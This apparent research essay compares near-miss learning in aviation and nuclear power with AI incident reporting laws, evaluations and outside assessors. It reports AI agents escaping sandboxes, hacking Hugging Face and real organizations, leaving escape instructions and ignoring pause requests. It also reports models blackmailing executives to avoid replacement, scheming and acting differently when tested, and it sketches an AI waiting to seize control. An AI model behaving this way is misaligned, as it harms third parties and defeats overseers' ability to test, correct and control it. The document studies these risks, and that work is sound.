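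In 2023, for example, NASA sent an alert about a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for it, so a pilot could have turned one way while the controller expected the other. The FAA replied that it would correct the charts, even though the mismatch had not caused a crash.

The system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in its early days. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. According to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, processing the reports costs roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 per report at the filing's upper estimate of 126,000 aviation reports a year.

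People choose whether to report, so the growth in reports does not mean that flying has become more dangerous, and the reports cannot be used to measure how often a hazard occurs. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### How nuclear operators police each other

The nuclear industry missed a warning much as aviation did before TWA 514. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the company that built the reactor urged his employer to give operators clearer instructions, but the company had not warned its other customers when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The operators there found the problem too late, and part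 of the reactor core melted.

The US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team spends about two weeks watching people work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Members also report significant events, such as a stuck valve, to INPO, which works out the lessons and tells the other plants what to change. At the next visit, inspectors check whether the plant has made those changes.

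Operators agreed to this because an accident at one plant threatens all of them. Within months of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors, though their owners had nothing to do with Fukushima.

An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose there are 25 operators, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of an accident that would lead the government to shut every plant for a year, at a cost of $2 billion to each operator. Each operator's expected yearly loss is $2 million from its own accidents and $48 million from the other 24 operators'. Inspections that halved the risk at every plant would save each operator about $25 million a year.

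But an operator that stayed out would still gain $24 million from inspections at the other plants. If membership cost $5 million a year, each operator would prefer to stay out while the others joined, so a shared danger is not enough to make everyone cooperate.

INPO's members therefore face other kinds of pressure. Their chief executives learn each other's grades at private meetings, which embarrasses anyone near the bottom. An insurer that the operators own considers the grades when it sets premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO's influence also depended on the government regulator in the background.

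The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania supports his point, because peer pressure worked there only after the regulator had acted. INPO criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner that its management was an embarrassment to the industry and the country, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

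US reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and now average fewer than one. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO deserves only part of the credit. Peer inspection has not caught everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the cooling water.

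In the earlier example of two firms, a shared loss gave the careful firm no advantage. INPO's history shows that a shared loss can still give careful firms a reason to inspect careless ones. But the nuclear operators had seen Three Mile Island, which frightened the public and ruined a reactor without killing anyone. It is less clear that they would have opened their control rooms to each other if they had only read that such an accident was possible.

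Other industries may find this harder to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US presidential commission recommended a safety institute modeled partly on INPO. The commission recognized that oil companies compete with each other and guard their technology, whereas most nuclear operators in INPO's early years were utilities with their own local customers. AI developers are more like the oil companies in this respect.

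Powerful members can also weaken an industry's own watchdog. Yue, Luo and Ingram (2013), in *The Failure of Private Regulation*, examined the New York Clearing House Association, through which Manhattan's commercial banks tried to keep their market orderly from 1853 to 1913. They argue that the association was less able to regulate because elites controlled how it distributed benefits.

### What learning across firms requires

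Aviation and nuclear power each involve many similar operations. Thousands of crews fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so one crew's mistake is a useful warning to the rest. Kim and Miner's finding that banks learn more from local failures also suggests that failures are more useful to learn from when they happen in similar circumstances. Because there are so many ordinary flights, researchers can also study what people do right. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 3* recommends changes in how analysts use safety data, partly to help them spot hazards before the usual indicators get worse.

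People who see a problem must also be able to report it safely. A pilot who descended too early may be the only person who knows why, and she has little reason to report it if she could lose her license for doing so. The FAA's protection excludes crimes and intentional violations, because otherwise a reckless pilot could escape punishment by filing a report.

Somebody then has to be able to change what other firms do. NASA cannot order an airport to repaint a runway or an airline to retrain its crews, so it depends on the FAA and others to act. *No Firm Is an Island* (Madsen and Desai, 2018) studied large airlines around the world between 1981 and 2011 and found that how quickly they learned from failure depended on how strongly and actively outside bodies monitored the industry.

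A collision in Washington shows what can happen when nobody acts on warnings. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records showing that, since October 2021, helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times, and much closer in 85 of those cases. Despite these records, the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

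A National Academies study in November 2026 found that hazardous gaps that contributed to the Reagan National collision persisted after it (Daleo, 2026, *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*). According to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), a conflict over altitude requirements for routes there was still unresolved 21 months after the crash. If a well-funded regulator can take that long over one airport, people should not assume that a warning about AI will lead to prompt changes at hundreds of firms.

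### When there is no warning to share

People have learned about at least one possible cause of extinction without suffering it. In July 1994 astronomers watched through telescopes as pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some about as wide as the Earth. Four years later NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer across, and it had done so by about 2011. This vicarious learning worked because physicists could calculate what a similar impact would do on Earth.

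Sharing reports between firms protects less against a catastrophe than against ordinary accidents. Suppose 100 firms run similar systems, and each reports an average of one near miss per accident. A firm that knows only about its own operations has a 50% chance of seeing a near miss before its first accident. If all 100 share their reports, its chance of hearing about a near miss before its own first accident rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

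But if any firm's accident would ruin all 100, they need a reported near miss before the first accident anywhere. The chance of that is only 50%, because more firms means more opportunities for catastrophe as well as more reports. Raising it to 99% would require 99 reported near misses for every catastrophe. The firms would also need to understand the first report and fix the problem before the catastrophe.

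If a failure has no smaller version, no pilot or engineer will ever have a near miss to report, however well the law protects them for reporting it. People would have to imagine the failure, which is the second method March and colleagues describe. Airlines do this by simulating accidents, but Haunschild and Sullivan note that events can combine in too many ways to simulate them all.

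## Learning about AI failures from incident reports and simulated tests

AI developers can learn from reports of each other's failures and from simulated failures. Incident reporting and simulated testing are both much newer in AI than in aviation. California's requirement to report serious AI incidents is less than a year old, and New York and the European Union have passed similar requirements that are not yet fully in effect.

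### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, and is partly meant to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait.

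Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which the National Law Review summarizes:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A California State Assembly analysis describes such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
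- A model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

A developer therefore has to report some kinds of deception even if nobody gets hurt, but most other near misses fall outside the law.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended before it takes effect, borrows most of its definitions from California. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Article 73 of the EU's AI Act instead covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or running a power grid, whether or not the system is especially powerful.

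| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later |
| What to report | Injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception involving a frontier model | Much the same as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law |
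| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Market regulator of the country where it happened |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours to an emergency authority if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Near misses | Only some deception | Only some deception | No |
| What other firms see | Yearly anonymized totals | Yearly reports from the new office | No duty to share |

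In the EU, Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

The two-day deadline in Article 73 applies to "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A fast report could help other countries protect themselves, but it would come too late for the country that suffered the disruption, because the disruption cannot be reversed.

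SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the best-known AI incident of its first year, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the break-in injured nobody and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. State officials agreed that the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned about it because the two companies chose to disclose it.

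In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident, which covers conduct that "could" get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some near misses, but the definition might still exclude a case where a model switched off a water plant's pumps without exposing any data.

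*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on September 18 to develop new safety rules. The resulting recommendations, published two months later, include wider incident reporting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies them partly by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Most of these were probably near misses compared with a catastrophe, and a good reporting system would collect them.

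### How many reports have arrived

California has not published the number of AI incident reports it has received. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services whether any had come in through the office's portal. Snow gave no number but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The office's first annual summary to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027, and the state's list of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed yet.

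Even a full set of reports might teach other developers little. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. State officials may pass them to legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that these copies may leave out whatever a company calls a trade secret. The annual summary will contain only anonymized and combined information. If it listed three losses of control, a rival's engineers would still not know which part of their own system to check.

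An account of a single failure can be much more useful. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs for similar incidents. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the same hearing that the search found three cases in which the company's models had gained access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic stopped the tests, told the organizations and asked an outside group to review the cases. Anthropic was learning from another company's failure, as airlines do, and it took weeks instead of years. This depended on OpenAI's decision to publish, which no law required.

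Guru added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with non-frontier models, so lowering the threshold for harm alone would not have covered that model.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also signed an agreement to privately share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as narrowly limited to national security and public safety. It may spread warnings faster than a government office could, but power companies and hospitals that use the models are not members.

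*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries for features that might suit AI. It distinguishes mandatory reporting thresholds from voluntary channels, which can be combined. A government could require reports of serious harm, with penalties for failing to report, and have a different body collect reports of near misses from people who would rather not talk to a regulator. SB 53 has a portal that the public can also use, but the same office runs it for everyone.

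### What public collections contain

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news stories and other reports about harm or near harm from AI. Its editors added 109 numbered incidents between February and April 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July. This 36% increase partly reflects how the editors searched for cases, rather than a change in how often incidents occurred. Atherton explains that many of the entries describe older events. During the first period the editors searched news from the Balkans for cases they had missed, and the second batch includes a concentrated collection from Kosovo.

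The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to label news stories. It separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where harm is plausible. The monitor classifies about 850 job cuts at Qantas as an incident because the airline's increased use of AI contributed to them. Another entry concerns a man charged in Singapore over an AI-generated picture of a crocodile in a reservoir, which set off an emergency search. These are real effects of AI, but a total that combines them with cases where people lost control of a model means very little.

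Better sorting helps with this. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how language models classify the database's entries by type of risk and severity, because people can no longer keep up with the volume. It does not help with a more basic problem, which is that the number of recorded incidents depends on three things at once:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × failure rate × chance that a failure gets recorded

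Suppose that companies use AI for a million tasks in one year, that 0.1% of the tasks fail, and that the press reports 5% of the failures. The database gains 50 entries. The next year companies use AI for three million tasks, the failure rate halves to 0.05%, and journalists, now more interested in AI, report 10% of the failures. The database gains 150 entries. The number of new entries per year has tripled even though the technology has become twice as reliable. To work out the failure rate from the entries, we would need to know how often people use AI and how many failures go unreported, and nobody knows either figure.

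Press collections are also more likely to miss failures that happen out of public view. A model that misbehaves inside a developer's own network may leave only a log. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can tell how often models in development have escaped at companies that kept quiet about it. Press collections are therefore useful for learning what kinds of failure are possible and for warning managers about ideas that have gone badly elsewhere, but they are a poor basis for claiming that catastrophe is becoming more or less likely.

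### Failures in invented companies

Developers can also learn by putting a model in an invented situation and watching what it does. This avoids the main weakness of market punishment, which is that someone has to be harmed before it works.

Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave 16 leading models from several developers an ordinary business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In control versions, where nobody threatened to replace the model and its goal did not conflict with the company's, the models did not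 attempt blackmail.

These percentages measure how often models chose blackmail after researchers had placed the compromising email where the model would find it and left few other ways to avoid replacement. They do not estimate how often models blackmail people in real offices, and the researchers said they had seen no such behavior in real use. The experiment resembles a crash test, in which engineers drive a car into a wall to find out what breaks.

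The tests led to changes. Anthropic published its code so that other developers could run the same scenarios. It also changed how it trains Claude, and reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in this test. In one experiment, training a model on good behavior in situations very similar to the test cut its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also explained the values behind the good choice, the rate fell to 3%. A developer that corrects only the behavior seen in a test may therefore fix less than it expects.

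*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. The researchers taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding relevant information from a user. They then ran 26 kinds of test they had not used in training. Covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

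Some of that fall may come from models recognizing the test instead of becoming more honest, so the improvement may be smaller outside tests. After the training, the models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief itself reduced covert actions.

### When a model recognizes a test

A good result on a test of whether a model will misbehave may be falsely reassuring if the model behaves well only because it thinks somebody is checking. Flight simulators don't have this problem, because a pilot wants to land safely even when she knows the smoke isn't real.

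*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92.

A model can behave very differently when it thinks it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 considered whether its situation was real before it acted. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since details of a run might have influenced both the model's conclusion and its behavior. It is still a good reason to doubt that a model's behavior in tests matches its behavior in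 real use.

Tests provide less evidence about how a model will behave in real use if the model can recognize them. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. If the tests resemble real use, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of misbehavior is below 0.3%. But if the model recognizes 900 of the tests and would behave well in those regardless, only the other 100 are informative, and the developer can only be confident that the rate is below about 3%. If the model recognizes every test, the developer can't put any limit on the rate. The test results are identical in all three cases, so the developer can't tell them apart without some other way to find out whether the model believed it was being tested.

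Researchers can make tests more realistic, look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, and compare test results with records of ordinary use. These methods help, but a realistic test of a dangerous ability can itself become dangerous, as happened in the tests behind Anthropic's three incidents. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but an outside vendor had left a connection open. Claude broke into real organizations whose names were very similar to those of the invented targets. Guru said that Anthropic was now running only tests without open internet access, but wanted to resume some online tests with better monitoring because customers use its models online.

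The incidents also show that even a convincing simulation contains only the dangers its designers thought of. Anthropic's evaluation was designed to measure how well Claude could hack, not to find out what would happen if an invented company shared a name with a real one and somebody forgot to disconnect the network. People discovered that danger only because the test went wrong in the real world, fortunately on a small scale.

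### Outside assessors at AI companies

An outsider with access to a company's internal systems might notice what the company's own testers missed. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets the evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no equity in the company.

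Anthropic has given the six METR staff equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). It cannot veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

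OpenAI has also brought in outside reviewers. John Lindsay, who works on strategic security at OpenAI, told the August hearing that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, were examining how the company's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. The security company CrowdStrike was helping with the response. According to the CalMatters transcript, Lindsay said the outside organizations were conducting their own reviews and would publish their findings.

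METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, quoted in the report, was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

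That right is valuable because readers at least know when a conclusion rests on hidden evidence, which is better than a report that leaves out the awkward parts without saying so. The subject was also unusually sensitive, so a report on an escaped agent might need fewer cuts. But other developers cannot check the hidden reasoning, and they may need the details to find the same weakness in their own systems.

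In aviation's reporting system, NASA removes the pilot's name and publishes the hazard, whereas METR names the AI company, which may remove the technical evidence. Airlines can accept NASA's practice partly because making the approach to Dulles safer gives none of them much of a commercial advantage. In AI, an explanation of why a model failed may also help a rival build a better one.

Removing names would also protect an AI company less than it protects a pilot. A report about a missed altitude could have come from almost any crew. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and their engineers could probably guess which one had an unusual failure.

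People who report AI problems also have weaker protection than pilots do. SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't protect outside evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism, even when its contract lets it publish.

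NASA has to wait for reports, but an assessor with internal access can look for problems that no employee has noticed or wants to mention. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff may recognize at one company a weakness they have already seen at the other. Nuclear inspectors in the United States pass on such lessons as part of their job, whereas METR's staff might need the first company's permission to warn the second.

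## Whether small failures come before large ones

Near-miss reports and simulated tests can prevent a catastrophe only if something smaller goes wrong first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to come first because organizations try AI systems on minor tasks before major ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think the worst dangers may stay hidden until a system can do enormous harm. Each view could be right about some dangers. A program that misreads prices will probably lose a little money before it loses a lot, but a system that behaves well to gain trust may avoid small failures.

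### The accident pyramid

The idea that small accidents come before large ones has a long history in factories. Herbert Heinrich, who studied accidents for an American insurance company, concluded in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody, according to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. Safety managers draw these numbers as a pyramid with the major injury at the top. Many came to believe that all three levels had the same causes, so getting rid of small accidents would also prevent most deaths.

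If AI failures came in these proportions and in random order, people would nearly always get a warning. The chance of at least ten lesser accidents before the first major one would be (329/330)^10, or about 97%.

Investigators of industrial disasters also tend to find precursors, such as the stuck valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant before the Three Mile Island accident. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill had a clear one. In December 2009, the crew of a North Sea rig owned by the drilling company Transocean concluded from a pressure test that their well was sealed, and began replacing the heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater. Gas surged up the well, but they closed it in time. Four months later, the crew of another Transocean rig, the Deepwater Horizon, made much the same mistake in the Gulf of Mexico, and the resulting explosion killed 11 people.

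Precursors are easier to find after a disaster than before it. Investigators search the files of a company whose well blew out, but they rarely search those of companies that had the same scare and no disaster. With hindsight and enough old files, they will nearly always find something that looks like a warning. A list of disasters with precursors therefore shows that warnings sometimes come before disasters, but not how often they do.

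### Clumsy failures by AI systems

Weak AI systems are likely to misbehave clumsily because they lack the skill to do it well or hide it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this expectation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates several smaller events that led up to it. On May 12 an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared software store, although they were supposed to work separately. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. In late June agents gained administrator access to the store, and on July 4 their activity put it out of service. The break-in at Hugging Face began about a week later.

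OpenAI had seen other signs too. The day before it disclosed its role in the break-in, it said it had paused a different unreleased model that escaped from a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about reported "red flags" inside the company, including an agent that had left future versions of itself instructions for escaping, as Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recounts.

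These events are good evidence that small failures can come before large ones. They were closely related and grew more serious over two months, and even the worst did limited damage, partly because of where it happened. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. If agents had first behaved this way in a hospital, the same level of skill could have produced a large failure with no smaller one before it.

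### Minor injuries and deaths in mines

Safety researchers have tested the accident pyramid with much more data than anyone has about AI. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether injuries and near misses in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. At first they seemed to, with each permanently disabling injury multiplying the odds of a fatal accident by 6.6 and each near miss raising them by 8%.

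But large mines have more accidents of every kind. When Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for the other kinds of incident, a disabling injury raised the odds of a death by only 37% and a near miss by 2%. Less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths.

*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) ran a similar analysis on 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, adjusting only for hours worked. Each near miss or less serious injury raised the odds of a fatal accident the next year by 2% to 4%. Disabling injuries, the strongest predictor in the earlier study, had no significant effect. The two studies share seven years of data, so their disagreement suggests that their detailed results are not very reliable.

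If each extra near miss raises the odds of a fatal accident by 3%, ten of them raise the odds by about a third. A mine with a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal accident next year would then have a chance of about 1 in 370. That is a good reason to investigate, but the mine would still most likely have no deaths. Both studies also treated any year with a death as a single event, so the Upper Big Branch explosion of 2010, which killed 29 miners, counted the same as an accident that killed one. The results therefore show little about whether small accidents predict disasters.

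Whether minor and major accidents have the same causes matters more than their exact ratio. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found different causes and another that found similar ones. Marriott, in *Triangular fallacy*, argues that there are few causal links, if any, and that work on minor accidents draws attention away from the lethal ones. A former safety director at General Motors noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. ISHN's *Preventing death on the job* adds that total workplace injuries in the United States fell steadily while deaths rose between 2003 and 2006. (The death rate did not change, so the figures show only that fewer injuries did not bring fewer deaths.)

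Preventing small accidents doesn't prevent large ones that have different causes. Teaching workers to lift boxes safely, for example, doesn't prevent gas explosions. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work, and managers were on board to congratulate the crew the day it exploded. An earlier near miss in the North Sea was a much better warning because the same operation had gone wrong in the same way. A chatbot's mistake about a refund policy is probably more like a lifting injury than that near miss. A company could correct thousands of such errors without making an AI system that runs a power grid any safer.

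### Estimating the risk of large failures

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose companies have made 1,000 comparable AI deployments without a catastrophe. As with the 1,000 clean tests in the earlier example, the 95% upper bound on the risk of catastrophe is about 0.3% per deployment, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 is about 5%.

At that rate, another 100,000 deployments would cause about 300 catastrophes. The true risk could be far lower, or zero, but we can't tell from the record. Companies would need about 300,000 clean deployments to bring the upper bound down to one expected catastrophe in 100,000, and even one is too many if it is irreversible. They would need about 30 million clean deployments to show that 100,000 carried less than a 1% chance of any catastrophe. The deployments would also have to be comparable, and a thousand chatbots in call centers are not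 much like one system that controls a water supply.

Small failures provide more information about large ones if the sizes of failures follow a regular pattern. Losses from some kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the number of losses larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). The exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The table starts from 1,000 AI failures in a year that each cost more than $1 million.

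| Size of loss | Expected number if α = 1 | If α = 1.5 | If α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above $1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Above $10 million | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| Above $100 million | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Above $1 billion | 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

People could estimate the risk of a billion-dollar failure before one had happened, as long as somebody recorded how much each smaller failure cost. Knowing only that there had been 1,000 failures above $1 million in a year would not be enough, because a billion-dollar failure might then be expected every year or once in a thousand years. The number above $10 million would help a great deal, since 100 such failures point to an exponent of 1 and the yearly rate, while ten point to an exponent of 2 and the much lower one.

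Estimating the risk of large failures from small ones works only if the large ones follow the same pattern. With an exponent of 1, the table implies roughly a 0.1% chance of a failure above $1 trillion in the same year. Suppose a separate weakness causes no small losses but has a 1% chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar one. The table would stay the same, but the total risk would be about 1.1%, eleven times the estimate.

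### What survival can show about risk

A society that has survived so far may also underestimate the danger because it could not have observed its own extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes records of past catastrophes misleading. "Anthropic" here refers to the conditions that observers need in order to exist. They focused mainly on natural dangers such as asteroids and enormous volcanic eruptions.

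Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and people survive an eruption only one time in ten. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those, as well as on the 500 that had no eruption. So 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. Anyone who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as survival becomes less likely. If nobody survived eruptions, no planet that still had people would have one in its past, however common eruptions were.

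The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues that survival is itself evidence of low risk, and that this cancels the bias. After ten such periods, people would remain on only two or three of the 1,000 dangerous planets, but on about 630 of 1,000 calmer planets where the chance of an eruption is 5% per period. Somebody alive after ten periods therefore probably lives on a calmer planet.

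The general calculation is short. If P is the chance of an eruption in each period and Q is the chance of surviving one, the probability of surviving n periods with k eruptions is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last factor is the same for every value of P, so it does not affect which value fits the record best. The best fit is k/n, the observed frequency, as it would be for someone estimating how often a coin lands heads.

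Thomas's argument looks right for a long record and a steady risk, but AI has neither. In the earlier example of two firms, a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe left an 82% chance of surviving 20 years. Someone who initially thought zero risk and a 1% yearly risk were equally likely would put the chance of zero risk at only 55% after 20 safe years. The record would be even weaker evidence about the next year if firms had given their systems more power in the meantime.

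### Dangers that need scale or connections

Some failures have no smaller version. One example is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, which was far more powerful than the bomb's designers had predicted. They had thought that one lithium isotope in the fuel was nearly inert, but fast neutrons from the fusion reaction split it, which produced more fuel.

The United States had not tested a bomb with this fuel before, so no smaller test had gone slightly wrong. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The physicists could perhaps have found the mistake in a laboratory, but only if they had thought to look for it.

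Connections between AI systems can also create a threshold above which failures can spread widely. Suppose each system that fails brings down R others on average. When R is below 1, an average incident involves 1/(1 − R) systems, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. When R is above 1, some incidents spread through a large part of the network. In a simple random network, about 18% of initial failures spread this far when R is 1.1, and about 58% when it is 1.5. Firms could raise R from 0.9 to 1.1 by adding a few connections each, without having seen a failure spread that widely.

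This threshold does give a warning. As R approaches 1, the average incident grows larger, even if the number of incidents stays the same, so a regulator who only counted incidents would miss the warning.

The Hugging Face break-in also depended on connections, in this case among OpenAI's agents. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they used improvised message boards to share discoveries and divide up work. OpenAI thinks this made them far more capable than any single agent would have been, so testing one agent at a time would have understated the danger. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, worries that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people. But OpenAI describes agents getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause, so their coordination was still fairly clumsy at this stage.

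### Systems that gain by waiting

A system with aims of its own might avoid small failures on purpose. Suppose it has a 5% chance of seizing control of its developer's computers today and would have a 60% chance in a year. A failed attempt would lead the developer to shut it down. If the system expects to still be running next year, with the same aims, it does better by waiting. It would behave well in the meantime, so its developer would see a reliable product.

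In *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares say there may be a warning before a catastrophe, but it probably won't be clear. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any obvious disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People might then fix that system's faults and learn little about the stronger one.

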